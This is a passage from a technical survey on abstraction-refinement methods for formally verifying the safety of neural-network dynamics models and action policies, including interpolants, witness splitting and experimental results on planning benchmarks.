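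The first half implies x₁ ≤ 1.5 and the second implies x₁ ≥ 6, so x₁ ≤ c is an interpolant whenever 1.5 ≤ c < 6. All these cuts separate the reachable part of M from the part that leads to failure, but only those with c from 2 to 5.6 end the loop. A verifier that always chooses the strongest interpolant, or always the weakest, produces one of the two endless sequences of cuts described earlier.

Rümmer points out that an inductive invariant that proves safety is a valid interpolant at every step of every spurious path. An interpolant needs to hold at just one point of one path, so it is only a candidate for an invariant.

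### Farkas multipliers

A solver can find an interpolant for linear inequalities by adding multiples of them. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no real solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to an impossible statement, such as −1 ≥ 0.

Take the case where the ReLU unit is off in the first step and on in the second. These four inequalities are enough for a contradiction:

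| Half of the path | Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − x₀ ≥ 0 | 1.75 |
| First | x₀/2 + 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 | 3.5 |
| Second | 3.5x₁ − 14 − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Second | x₂ − 7 ≥ 0 | 1 |

The total is −15.75 ≥ 0, which is impossible. Adding only the two rows from the first half gives 5.25 − 3.5x₁ ≥ 0, or x₁ ≤ 1.5, which is an interpolant. It follows from the first half because the multipliers are not negative, and it contradicts the second half because adding the remaining rows gives the impossible total. It does not contain x₀ because x₀ cancels out in the total and does not appear in the second half.

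The rows from the second half add up to 3.5x₁ − 21 ≥ 0, or x₁ ≥ 6. Its negation, x₁ < 6, is also an interpolant, so the same proof gives both a strong and a weak interpolant, and any bound between them is valid too. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that lets the user set the strength with a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of one half would put the cut at 3.75, midway between 1.5 and 6. This cut ends the loop, as halving M does.

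The result also depends on which contradiction the solver finds. Here the unit is on in the second step, so x₁ ≥ 5, which already contradicts x₁ ≤ 1.5. A solver that used this shorter proof would get x₁ < 5 as the weak interpolant, and this cut would end the loop.

### One predicate for each state of the path

A sequence interpolant has one condition for each state of the path, I₀, I₁, …, I_k. All initial states satisfy I₀, every step from a state that satisfies one condition leads to a state that satisfies the next, and no unsafe state satisfies I_k. Solvers can compute the sequence from a single refutation. With Farkas multipliers, the weighted sum of the inequalities up to x₀ gives I₀, the sum up to x₁ gives I₁, and so on.

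The refutation must also cover the other ReLU cases. In the running example, three cases are enough because the path is already impossible if the unit is on in the first step.

| Unit in step 1 | Unit in step 2 | Condition on x₀ | Condition on x₁ | Condition on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | either | x₀ ≤ 1 | false | false |
| off | off | true | true | x₂ ≤ 3.5 |
| off | on | x₀ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≤ 1.5 | x₂ ≤ −8.75 |
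| Combined | | x₀ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≤ 1.5 | x₂ ≤ 3.5 |

The solver joins the cases for a state with "or" if they differ in an earlier step, because the condition has to cover every way a run could have reached the state. It joins them with "and" if they differ in a later step, because the condition also has to rule out every way the run could continue to failure.

The new predicates are x ≤ 1, x ≤ 1.5 and x ≤ 3.5. The last completes the proof, since no step leads from a state with x ≤ 3.5 to one with x > 3.5. When the unit is off in both steps, the solver can derive x₂ ≤ 3.5 from x₁ ≤ 5, the condition for the unit to be off, without using the initial states. This is partly luck, because using the stronger fact x₁ ≤ 1.5 would have given x₂ ≤ 1.75 and produced the first two cuts of the endless sequence. Rümmer points out that proofs tend to use only necessary facts, which is why interpolants often apply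 beyond the path they came from.

### Why the whole sequence removes the path

Suppose the verifier adds every condition in the sequence as a predicate. Each condition then holds for all states in a cell or for none. A path through the new graph starts in a cell that contains an initial state, so the whole cell satisfies I₀. If the edges are exact, some state in this cell has a successor in the next cell. That successor satisfies I₁, so every state in the next cell does too. The same argument applies at each later step, so the last cell satisfies I_k and contains no unsafe state.

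A single interpolant may not be enough. In the earlier example where p and q share one cell and r and s share the next, separating r from s left a version of the path in place. A sequence interpolant separates both pairs in the same round.

The formula used here includes the initial states, the steps and the unsafe states, but not the cells in between, so its interpolants remove every path of the same length. The verifier can also require each state to lie in its cell on the path. This may fix the phases of many ReLU units and shorten the refutation, but the interpolants are then guaranteed to remove only paths through pieces of those cells.

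The argument fails if the graph contains edges that no state takes. Suppose the verifier uses the strongest sequence for the running example, which cuts M at 1.5 and 1.75, but computes edges with the hasty bounds. These bounds place the successors of A in [0.5, 2], so the verifier adds a false edge from A to (1.75, 7). The path A, (1.75, 7), U remains in the graph, although the solver has proved it impossible.

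One remedy is to use the refutation to correct the edges as well. It proves that no step leads from a state satisfying one condition to a state violating the next, so the verifier can delete every edge that would require such a step. In *Interpolant-Based Transition Relation Approximation*, Jhala and McMillan (2007) similarly start with a rough approximation of a program's steps and tighten it with interpolants. They found that the rough approximation alone fails even on very simple programs if the property concerns data in arrays. Their method needed fewer rounds of refinement than an older one by Das and Dill, which corrects the approximation using a particular counterexample without taking the property to be proved into account.

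Exact edges are sufficient to remove the spurious path, but not always necessary. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose states are graphs, where no algorithm can decide every implication between predicates. It uses weakest preconditions as predicates, and these still remove the spurious path when the tool relies only on the implications it proves. However, proving these implications takes so long that the tool can analyse only very small examples.

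### Languages that grow in levels

The two endless sequences of cuts show that removing each path is not enough to end the loop. In *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (2006), Jhala and McMillan addressed this problem by restricting which predicates the solver may choose. They call a method complete if it eventually finds predicates sufficient for a proof whenever such predicates exist. The usual methods were incomplete and often ran forever on simple examples.

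The verifier can arrange the predicates in finite levels, each containing the previous one, and move to a higher level only if no predicate in the current one rules out the spurious path. In the running example, the first level could contain x ≤ c for whole numbers c from 0 to 7, the second could add halves, and the third could add quarters. The whole numbers with 1.5 ≤ c < 6 are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Choosing any of them ends the loop, so the verifier succeeds in the first round.

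Tsukada, Unno and colleagues (2025), in *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms*, give a general termination theorem for methods of this kind. For CEGAR, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose the predicates in some level are sufficient to prove the model safe.
2. These predicates rule out every spurious path, so the verifier never has to go beyond that level.
3. The verifier keeps all its predicates, so a path it has removed cannot return. Each new spurious path therefore requires at least one new predicate.
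4. The level is finite, so the verifier must eventually find a proof.

The third step assumes that the new predicates remove the path. If there are false edges, the same path could return even after the verifier has added every predicate in the level.

The first step is also essential. Tsukada and colleagues show that the loop cannot end if the available predicates can refute each spurious path but cannot prove the whole system safe. Suppose the only predicates for the running example, apart from those defining A and U, were x ≤ 2 − 2^(−n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …. They would refute every spurious path, since x is at most 2 − 2^(−n) after n steps of a run. But any finite selection of them would leave a cell from just below 2 up to 7 that contains both reachable states and states that step into U.

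If the predicates are bounds along fixed directions, the verifier can search a level by computing the largest possible successor and rounding it up to the next permitted bound. If the permitted bounds are whole numbers, the initial bound of 1 leads to 1.5, which rounds up to 2. The largest successor of the states up to 2 is also 2, so the verifier has found an inductive set. If the rounded bounds had reached the unsafe states, it would have repeated the calculation at the next level. Like the hasty bounds in the earlier example, rounding can move a cut past the fixed point that exact bounds only approach.

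The theorem gives little idea of the running time. Suppose a model has four state variables and the first level contains half-spaces whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. There are 80 such directions, so with 100 permitted bounds for each, the level contains 8,000 predicates. The theorem guarantees only that the verifier needs at most 8,000 rounds at this level. Each round may also be slow, since the verifier must decide whether the current level contains a refutation. *Relaxed Stratification*, by Terauchi and Unno, describes this search as very hard for many logical theories used in practice. It shows that the search need not be exact, as long as the refinement procedure can only produce proofs from a finite language.

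A verifier can also build an invariant from interpolants without splitting any cells. McMillan's 2003 algorithm starts with the set of initial states and computes an interpolant between the set's successors and the states that lead to failure within k steps. It adds the interpolant's states to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. If the first interpolant in the running example is x ≤ 3.75, the algorithm needs only one more check, because the successors of these states are at most 2.875.

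Rümmer notes that this algorithm is certain to succeed only under conditions that infinite systems usually don't meet. One condition is a limit on the number of steps that any state needs to reach failure. The running example has no such limit, since a run from just above 5.6 can take arbitrarily long. Rümmer adds that the algorithm still tends to perform well on infinite systems.

### Simple interpolants as new directions

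Another way to avoid overly specific predicates is to prefer simple interpolants. In *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues look for sequences of interpolants in which each one is a single half-space, an idea they take from Albarghouthi and McMillan. For hybrid automata with convex constraints on the state, its rate of change and the switches between modes, they prove that every spurious path has such a sequence, apart from some pathological cases.

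They use the half-spaces to tighten enclosures, not to split cells. A template is a list of directions. For each direction d, the verifier computes the largest value of d·x over a set of states, and these bounds form a polyhedron around the set. When a path turns out to be spurious, the verifier adds the directions of the interpolating half-spaces to the template, but not their positions. The tightest bound in each direction is at least as strict as the interpolant, so the same spurious path cannot reappear. This removes all counterexamples that visit the same modes in the same order, however long the system stays in each mode.

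Bogomolov and colleagues compared starting with an empty template with starting with an octagonal one. They also ran PHAVer, an established tool that computes with exact polyhedra. The table shows some of their larger safe systems with linear constraints. The second and third columns are for runs that started with an empty template. The time limit was 24 hours.

| System | Spurious counterexamples | Directions found | Time, empty | Time, octagonal | Time, PHAVer |
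|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's protocol, 4 processes | 259 | 440 | 34 s | 1,213 s | 135 s |
| Fischer's protocol, 5 processes | 1,379 | 2,335 | 860 s | no result | 78,807 s |
| Cruise control, 6 cars | 160 | 160 | 43 s | no result | 1,455 s |
| Cruise control, 7 cars | 384 | 384 | 573 s | no result | no result |
| Clock synchronisation, 17 components | 577 | 578 | 240 s | no result | no result |

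Starting with an empty template was faster because the verifier added only directions that a counterexample required. For Fischer's protocol with five processes, computing the interpolants took about 2 of the 860 seconds. Almost all the rest was spent on abstractions that ended in another spurious path. But the directions did not always generalise well. In the cruise-control system, the verifier found one direction per counterexample, and the number of counterexamples more than doubled with each additional car.

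*Space-time Interpolants* (Frehse, Giacobbe and Henzinger) extends the method to affine differential equations. The states these systems reach over an interval of time need not form a convex set, so a single half-space may not be enough. The verifier then divides the interval and looks for a half-space for each piece. Unlike adding a new direction, dividing the interval adds abstract states.

One of their examples compares interpolation with plain halving on a system whose runs spiral outwards around a box they must not enter. With a fixed octagonal template, the verifier repeatedly halved the time intervals. At a width of 1/64 its enclosures avoided the box, but they kept covering new states, so it had no proof for unlimited time. With directions from interpolants, intervals of 1/16 were enough to avoid the box and complete the proof. When the verifier made each interval as wide as the interpolants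 allowed, the average width was about 1/8 and five directions were enough.

In larger tests on an oscillator with a filter, the number of spurious counterexamples stayed at seven as the number of variables rose from 3 to 13, and the verifier never needed more than 19 directions. The total time rose from 1.7 to 545 seconds, and computing interpolants took 525 seconds of the total for the largest system. Interpolation can therefore take most of the time even without a neural network. With ten variables, the method took 158 seconds, compared with 9.1 for Flow* and 0.36 for SpaceEx, another established tool, but those two tools covered only a limited period.

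Template refinement would not help with the running example, because a line has only two directions and there are no others to find. The tightest upper bounds are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Interpolants can provide the direction of a cut, but the verifier must still choose its position, for example by rounding to a permitted bound.

### Interpolating through a neural network

The path formula for a learned dynamics model contains one copy of the network for each step, so a network with 64 ReLU units becomes 320 units over five steps. The refutation is a tree of on-or-off cases with a Farkas proof at the end of each branch. The solver can often rule out many cases together, but the tree may still be very large. The method also requires a piecewise linear network. For polynomial models, sum-of-squares proofs can replace Farkas multipliers, but units such as tanh are not polynomial.

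Convex interpolants may no longer exist, because a ReLU network can map a convex set to a non-convex one. Suppose a network maps x to (x, y), where y = |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The interval from −2 to 2 then becomes a V. If the failure-leading state is (0, 1), it lies between the two arms, so any half-plane that contains the whole V also contains this state. Splitting on the sign of x gives one half-plane for each arm, and the interpolant is "y ≤ x or y ≤ −x". With more units, the interpolant can combine many more half-spaces.

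Labbaf and colleagues measured such interpolants for neural classifiers to explain why a network assigns an input to a particular class. The first formula fixes the input, and the second describes the network and requires it to output a different class. These formulas contradict each other, so they have an interpolant, and the network assigns every input that satisfies it to the original class. In a refinement loop, the reachable states would replace the fixed input, and the next cell of the path would replace the other classes.

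These experiments involved neither dynamics nor a refinement loop. The two studies of hybrid automata ran the full loop, but on systems with hand-written equations. So none of the three studies tested the full loop on learned dynamics.

The three classifiers predicted heart attack risk from 13 inputs using 50 hidden units, obesity levels from 15 inputs using 40, and handwritten digits from 784 pixels using 200. The table shows the average number of inequalities in an interpolant and the average time for the digit classifier.

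| Type of interpolant | Heart attack | Obesity | Digits | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest type tested | 20 | 29 | 927 | 9.2 s |
| Farkas | 51 | 46 | 209 | 10.1 s |
| Midway | 51 | 46 | 209 | 10.3 s |
| Negated second half | 51 | 46 | 209 | 10.4 s |
| Weakest type tested | 198 | 64 | 67,331 | 10.6 s |

The strongest interpolants described only the original input, so they were useless as generalisations. In a refinement loop, the equivalent would be a cut that follows the reachable states exactly, such as x ≤ 1.5. The weakest interpolants covered the most inputs, but on the digit classifier they contained more than 300 times as many inequalities as the three types of intermediate strength.

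The sizes in the three middle rows match the number of hidden units plus the number of other classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the solver used about one condition per unit, even for units that mattered little. Removing every unnecessary inequality shortened the Farkas interpolants for the heart-attack classifier from 51 inequalities to about 4, but increased the average time from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. On the two larger classifiers, it exceeded the limit of two hours for 50 inputs.

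A refinement loop would be harder because it would have to handle a set of states instead of a single input, so fewer units would be fixed at the start. On the heart-attack classifier, starting from boxes instead of single inputs raised the average time from 0.04 to 2.5 seconds. The loop would also have to reason about several copies of the network in succession, which is much like using a deeper network. Labbaf and colleagues tested networks with one to four hidden layers and found that interpolation time rose steeply with depth. They attribute this to their general-purpose solver, which isn't optimised for neural networks, so a specialised solver might do better.

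Labbaf and colleagues also computed boxes in which the class cannot change. These are simpler than interpolants but took more solver calls. For the heart-attack classifier, a box had about 9 inequalities and took 40 solver calls and 0.53 seconds to compute, whereas an interpolant had 51 inequalities and took one call and 0.04 seconds. Neither kind of region generally contained the other.

The verifier can add a large interpolant as one predicate or add each of its half-spaces as a separate predicate. A single predicate divides each cell into at most two pieces, but these may have complicated, non-convex shapes that make later edges harder to compute. Separate predicates keep the cells' shapes simple but can produce a very large number of cells. With four state variables, 51 half-spaces can divide the space into as many as 272,052 pieces, by the formula for counting regions between hyperplanes.

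## Splitting between two concrete states in neural policy verification

Interpolants come from a proof that covers one copy of the network for every step of the path, and this proof can be very large. A verifier can avoid the proof by using two concrete states in the failing cell, one that a run reaches and one that steps into the next cell of the path. A bound on a single variable is enough to put them in different cells. Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues developed this approach for neural policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

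### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced policy predicate abstraction in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). It applies to planning problems with known rules. A state is a list of integer variables, each with a finite range. The rules specify in which states each action is possible and how it changes the variables. An action may have several outcomes, and the verifier allows for all of them. A ReLU network scores each action based on the current state, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The rules and the network together form the learned dynamics model.

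As in ordinary predicate abstraction, a cell contains all states that give the same answers to a list of predicates. An edge from one cell to another has an action attached to it, and exists if at least one state in the first cell meets three conditions:

- the action is possible there,
- the action leads into the second cell,
- the network picks this action there.

Ordinary predicate abstraction lacks the last condition because it allows every possible action.

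Suppose x and y are integers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action requires x ≥ y and subtracts 1 from x. The action moves a state from the cell where x ≥ y to the cell where x < y only if x ≥ y and x − 1 < y, which means x = y. Since x cannot fall below 0, this leaves the five states from (1, 1) to (5, 5). There is an edge from the first cell to the second if the network picks the action in at least one of these states.

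The verifier first checks the conditions that don't involve the network, since this takes little time. If they can be met, it adds the network and lets the variables take fractional values, because Marabou works with real numbers. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no edge. If Marabou returns a solution with x = 2.5, the verifier searches x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately, and keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out. The resulting edges are exact. When Vinzent and colleagues gave the exact problem directly to a general-purpose solver, it built the abstraction in only a few cases.

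In the 2022 version, people had to supply the predicates. On a car-racing task, the verifier could not prove anything safe until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable, so that each cell contained a single state. On a blocks task, it succeeded as soon as they distinguished every value of every variable except those recording the cost of moves. An automatic method has to find out which distinctions the proof needs.

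### Two reasons for a spurious path

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice of predicates. Its method refines the abstraction according to why a path is spurious. Either the rules allow no run along the path, whatever actions the network selects, or they allow one but the network selects a different action somewhere along it.

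A whole-number version of the running example shows the difference. Let x be measured in tenths, so it ranges from 0 to 100. Runs start in A = {0, …, 10}, and every x ≥ 70 is unsafe. The two actions are "settle", which moves x up to two units towards 20, and "jump", which sets x to 100. The network gives "settle" a score of 0 and "jump" a score of max(0, x − 50) − 9.5, so the policy selects "jump" when x ≥ 60 and "settle" otherwise.

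The middle cell is M = {11, …, 69}. One path settles from A into M and then jumps into the unsafe cell U. Real runs enter M at 11 or 12. The rules allow a jump from either state, but the network settles instead, so the path is spurious because of the network. If the rules allowed jumps only from 60 upwards, the path would be impossible even with a different network.

The refinement loop works as follows:

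1. Search the graph for a path to an unsafe cell. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Ignore the network and ask a solver whether the rules allow a run along the path. If they don't, add predicates from weakest preconditions.
3. If they do, check whether such a run exists in which the network picks every action on the path. If it does, the policy is unsafe.
4. If it doesn't, take a state s that a run reaches along the path and in which the network picks another action. Separate s from a witness, which is a state in the same cell that takes the edge to the next cell.
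5. Repeat with the new predicates.

The verifier doesn't have to search for the witness, because it already found one when it established that the edge exists.

### Refining with weakest preconditions

The weakest precondition of a condition under an action describes exactly the states in which the action is possible and makes the condition true. The verifier computes it by substituting the action's effect into the condition. In the example with x and y, the action subtracts 1 from x and the condition afterwards is x < y, so the condition beforehand is x − 1 < y, with the requirement x ≥ y. Since the rules are linear, the result is again a combination of linear inequalities. Starting from this new condition, the verifier can repeat the computation for each earlier action on the path, working backwards.

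If jumps are possible only from 60 upwards, the weakest precondition of being unsafe after a jump is x ≥ 60. This predicate separates the reachable states of M from the failure-leading ones and completes the proof. Like the cut from the weakest interpolant, this cut lies at the edge of the failure-leading part, so the loop would never end on the original running example.

Substitution would be much harder for a network, because the weakest precondition of a network's decision can be a union of many polyhedra, one or more for each activation pattern. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann avoid this by using weakest preconditions only for the rules, and concrete states when the network causes the spurious path.

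### Witness splitting and concretization exclusion

Witness splitting compares the reached state s with the witness w. For each variable that is larger in w than in s, the verifier adds the predicate that the variable is at least its value in w. For each variable that is smaller in w, it adds the predicate that the variable is at most its value in w. It adds no predicate for variables with equal values.

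In the whole-number example, suppose that s is 12 and the solver returned the witness 65. The new predicate, x ≥ 65, splits M into {11, …, 64} and {65, …, 69}. The network still jumps from 60 to 64, so the same path remains through the first of these cells. The next witness might be 62, which gives the predicate x ≥ 62. The loop ends when the solver returns 60, because every state in {11, …, 59} settles without going above 59.

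The number of cuts therefore depends on which witnesses the solver returns. The verifier needs one cut if the solver returns 60 first, and ten if the solver works down one by one from 69. If the solver returned each remaining witness with equal probability, the verifier would need about three cuts on average.

The alternative method, concretization exclusion, separates s from all other states in its cell. It is named after concretizations, which are concrete runs that follow an abstract path. The method does not depend on the choice of witness, but it can end up separating the reachable states one at a time. In the example, runs pass through every state in M from 11 to 20. If each exclusion removes one state and leaves the rest of the cell together, the verifier needs ten exclusions. A wider range of reachable states would require more exclusions but the same number of witness splits.

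### What each refinement guarantees

Both methods guarantee strict refinement. The network picks different actions in s and w, so the two states differ in at least one variable, and the split puts them in different cells. Cutting on one of the differing variables is enough, although the original method cuts on all of them.

Weakest preconditions can remove the trace in a single round if the verifier adds the condition for every step of the path. The argument is the same as for a sequence interpolant, since each condition again holds for all states in a cell or for none.

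A single witness split may leave the trace in place, as the cut at 65 does. But there are only finitely many states, so the trace must disappear after finitely many splits, and the whole loop must end with either a proof or a real failure.

This guarantee is little help in estimating the running time. In the worst case, the loop could continue until every state had its own cell, and the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame, has 362,880 arrangements even without counting move costs. In the experiments, proofs for this puzzle needed fewer than 130 predicates on average.

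The guarantee also disappears if the variables are continuous. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues apply the method to a robot whose position and sensor readings are real numbers. The abstraction needs no change, because finitely many predicates still define finitely many cells.

### Experiments on planning tasks

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann tested the full loop on planning tasks with a 12-hour limit per run. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. In the blocks tasks, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. Moves can fail, and a failure adds to the recorded cost of moving that block or tile. Some networks receive these costs as inputs, while others ignore them.

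*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, a later study of the same method by Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, reports averages over ten runs with different random seeds. The table shows the results of witness splitting on three tasks in which the network ignores the cost of moves. A run that reached the time limit counts as 24 hours in the averages.

| Task | Units per layer | Refinement rounds | Rounds caused by the network | Final predicates | Time |
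|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 11 | 3 | 21 | 5 s |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 36 | 6 | 62 | 13,000 s |
| 8-puzzle | 32 | 72 | 7 | 126 | 32,000 s |

Most rounds dealt with paths that the rules alone made impossible. The network caused fewer than half of the rounds on 15 of the 16 instances the study solved. Better splitting for the network's decisions can therefore improve only part of the loop.

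Larger networks took much longer. With four blocks and networks that take costs into account, the average time rose from 15 seconds for 16 units per layer to 1,400 seconds for 32 and 69,000 for 64. The number of rounds hardly changed, at 12, 13 and 9, so almost all of the increase came from longer rounds.

The main competitor was nuXmv, an established model checker not specialised in neural networks. None of its methods proved any of the neural policies safe, whereas policy predicate abstraction proved many safe. Reasoning about the network one step at a time probably explains an important part of this advantage. In the 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues also used a solver to search for an unsafe run of a given length, which requires a copy of the network for each step. This quickly found short unsafe runs where they existed, but outside the racing task it never got beyond seven steps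 in 12 hours. Listing all the states that the policy can reach used up the 4 GB of memory on every task except racing.

The comparison with nuXmv is less one-sided when the policy is a tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Jain and colleagues replace the network with such an ensemble and use a solver built for it. They found that nuXmv and policy predicate abstraction each did well on different instances, but nuXmv's own version of predicate abstraction, which is the closest to their method, solved none of them. Tree ensembles trained to imitate the networks were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks, and the policies were of similar quality.

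Some of the safety proofs for networks are weaker than they seem, because the original method lets a policy pick an action that is impossible in the current state. The run then stops, so a policy that gets stuck can count as safe. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) restricts the policy to the highest-scoring action that is possible in the current state. With this restriction, a network with 32 units per layer that the earlier method had proved safe on the 8-puzzle turned out to be unsafe.

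The restriction makes each edge harder to compute because every other action must either score lower than the chosen one or be impossible, which adds many alternatives to the formula. Without the restriction, every other action must simply score lower. On one task with four blocks, a direct encoding of the restriction increased the time from 8 seconds to 14,568 seconds, and a better encoding reduced it to 31 seconds.

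### Where to cut between the two states

Witness splitting does not have to cut at the witness. Any cut between the values of a variable in s and w separates the two states. Vinzent and colleagues compare three positions:

- **At the witness.** The network is known to pick the action there, but the cut may be far from the decision boundary, where the policy changes from one action to another.
- **Halfway.** The cut lies midway between the two values.
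- **At an estimated decision boundary.** The verifier estimates how far it can move from the witness towards s before the network's choice changes, and cuts there.

The running example strongly favours the halfway cut. Suppose a run has reached 1.2 and the witness is 6.5, which steps to 8.75. The midpoint, 3.85, lies between 2 and 5.6, so cutting there ends the loop. A cut at 6.5 leaves the states from 6 to 6.5 in the same cell as the reachable ones, so the path A, M, U remains. The halfway cut works for any reached state and witness in this example, because every reached state lies in (1, 1.5] and every witness in [6, 7), which puts the midpoint between 3.5 and 4.25.

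Cutting at the witness can go on forever here, because the states are continuous. Even if the solver always returned the lowest witness, the cuts would follow the endless sequence from 6 down towards 5.6. In the whole-number version, cutting at the decision boundary succeeds, and there are only ten witnesses above it.

The estimated boundary also works in the whole-number version. With s = 12 and w = 65, the two actions score equally at 59.5, about a tenth of the way from w to s. A search with the study's precision stops at one eighth of the way, so the cut falls at about 58.4 and completes the proof. The ReLU unit switches at 50, so this boundary is not an activation boundary.

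### Choosing the variables

Splitting on every variable that differs between the two states can create many unnecessary cells. Suppose the whole-number example has a second variable y that never changes and has no effect on the network. If y is 3 in the reached state and 14 in the witness, witness splitting adds y ≥ 14 as well as the bound on x. Predicates apply everywhere, so y ≥ 14 also divides A and U. The graph then has eight cells instead of four, although y is irrelevant to the spurious path.

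To find the variables that matter, Vinzent and colleagues adapted a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, which Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) present in *VeriX*. The original method looks for a set of pixels that settles the classifier's decision: as long as these pixels stay the same, limited changes to the others cannot alter the result. The adapted version looks for variables that can move from their values in w towards their values in s without changing the network's action:

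1. Choose a fraction ε between 0 and 1. A free variable may move up to this fraction of the way from w to s, while the others keep their values in w.
2. Go through the variables, starting with the one that affects the network's scores least. Free this variable together with those that are already free, and ask the solver whether the network always picks the same action.
3. If it does, leave the variable free and treat it as irrelevant. Otherwise, fix it again and treat it as relevant.
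4. Use binary search to find the smallest ε for which at least one variable is relevant, to within 0.05.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the original procedure on an example with nine features. The solver confirms that the first three can vary together without changing the result. If the fourth also varies, the result can change, so the fourth belongs to the explanation. After all nine checks, the explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8.

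The relevant set is minimal because freeing any of its members could change the action. It may not be the smallest such set, since the result depends on the order of the checks. To choose the order, the verifier sets each variable in turn to its lowest and highest values, keeps the rest of w unchanged, and adds up the resulting differences in the action scores. The solver calls take negligible time compared with computing the edges of the graph.

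In the example with y, the network ignores that variable, so the solver confirms that y can vary freely. Only x is relevant, so the verifier adds one predicate instead of two. This method checks the network's decision over the whole permitted range, whereas the halving rules that compare the effects of different axes check only a few points. But it only considers changes near a single witness, so another witness in the same cell could give a different set of relevant variables.

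### Results of the selection study

The study compared seven combinations of cut position and variable selection on 18 instances, 16 of which were solved by at least one combination. It tested cutting on all differing variables, on those chosen by explanation, and on only the most sensitive variable. As a baseline, one version chose both the variables and the cut points at random. The table gives average times in seconds for four of the instances, with the number of units per layer in brackets.

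| Variables | Cut | 6 blocks, costs ignored (16) | 8 blocks, costs ignored (16) | 8-puzzle, costs ignored (32) | 6 blocks, costs used (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differing | at the witness | 92 | 13,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| All differing | halfway | 2,800 | 14,000 | 33,000 | 23,000 |
| By explanation | at the witness | 75 | 4,200 | 19,000 | 8,200 |
| By explanation | halfway | 98 | 23,000 | 33,000 | 6,300 |
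| By explanation | estimated boundary | 92 | 13,000 | 43,000 | 4,100 |
| Most sensitive | halfway | 240 | 13,000 | 42,000 | 6,000 |
| Random | random | 180 | 40,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 |

No combination was clearly the best. Versions that chose variables by explanation had the lowest average time on seven instances, those that cut on all differing variables on five, those that cut on the most sensitive variable on three, and those that chose at random on one. On nine of the 16 instances, all seven combinations, including random choice, had times within the same order of magnitude. However, random choice failed in all ten runs on two instances that the original version solved at least once.

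The times also varied greatly between runs with different seeds. For every combination, the standard deviation was of the same order of magnitude as the mean on at least half of the solved instances. One reason may be that the solver's choice of witness affects the cuts, as in the whole-number example, where the loop could take from one to ten cuts.

Cutting at the witness did better overall than cutting at the other two positions, although the running example suggests otherwise. With all differing variables, it was faster than halfway cutting on 11 of the 16 instances. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 16 tosses about one time in ten. With variables chosen by explanation, the cut at the witness was fastest on eight instances, the halfway cut on four and the estimated boundary on three.

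The meaning of the variables may explain part of this difference. In the running example, x is a quantity, and the successful cuts form a wide interval around the middle of M. In a puzzle, a variable may hold the number of the square that a tile occupies. The number 4 is halfway between 2 and 6, but square 4 need not be between squares 2 and 6 in any relevant sense. Learned models of physical systems mostly have variables that are quantities, like position and speed, so halfway cuts could well do better for them than they did in this study.

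Choosing variables by explanation reduced the number of predicates added because of the network, but it did not make the final abstraction noticeably smaller. The verifier mostly made up for the missing predicates by adding others through weakest preconditions. On the 8-blocks instance in the table, with the cut at the witness, the number of predicates added because of the network fell from 27 to 11, but the number of rounds rose from 36 to 52, and the final total was 62 predicates in both cases. On all 16 instances, network-caused rounds added fewer predicates, the total number of rounds rose, and the final number of predicates differed by at most five.

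Vinzent and colleagues consider the results largely inconclusive. Because random choice did so well, they suspect that the tasks were too small to show the benefit of a targeted choice. They suggest combining several strategies, because different ones worked best on different tasks.

### Refinement with probabilities

In the 2026 paper on probabilistic verification, Vinzent and colleagues still handle a single spurious path with weakest preconditions if the rules make it impossible and with witness splitting if the network does. But a counterexample may now need many paths, because the policy counts as unsafe only if the probability of failure exceeds a given limit.

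This means a counterexample can also be spurious when each of its paths is possible on its own but from a different start state, so that no single start state has a high enough probability of failure. The verifier then takes a start state for each path and separates these states by adding bounds at their values, much as it separates s from w. Each split is again a strict refinement, so the loop still ends.

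Within 12 hours, the method determined the highest probability of failure to within 0.05 on 16 of 32 instances. On most of the others, it ran out of time or memory while its bounds were still wider than that, and some were too wide to be useful. On a transport task, checking whether the network would follow individual paths took almost all the time spent analysing counterexamples.

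## Splitting the hidden states of recurrent networks with classifiers

Witness splitting separates two concrete states with bounds on single variables, which suits planning tasks because each variable has a meaning. The state of a recurrent neural network can be a list of hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) instead train a small classifier on whole state vectors and split the abstract state along the classifier's boundary.

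### A recurrent network as a dynamics model

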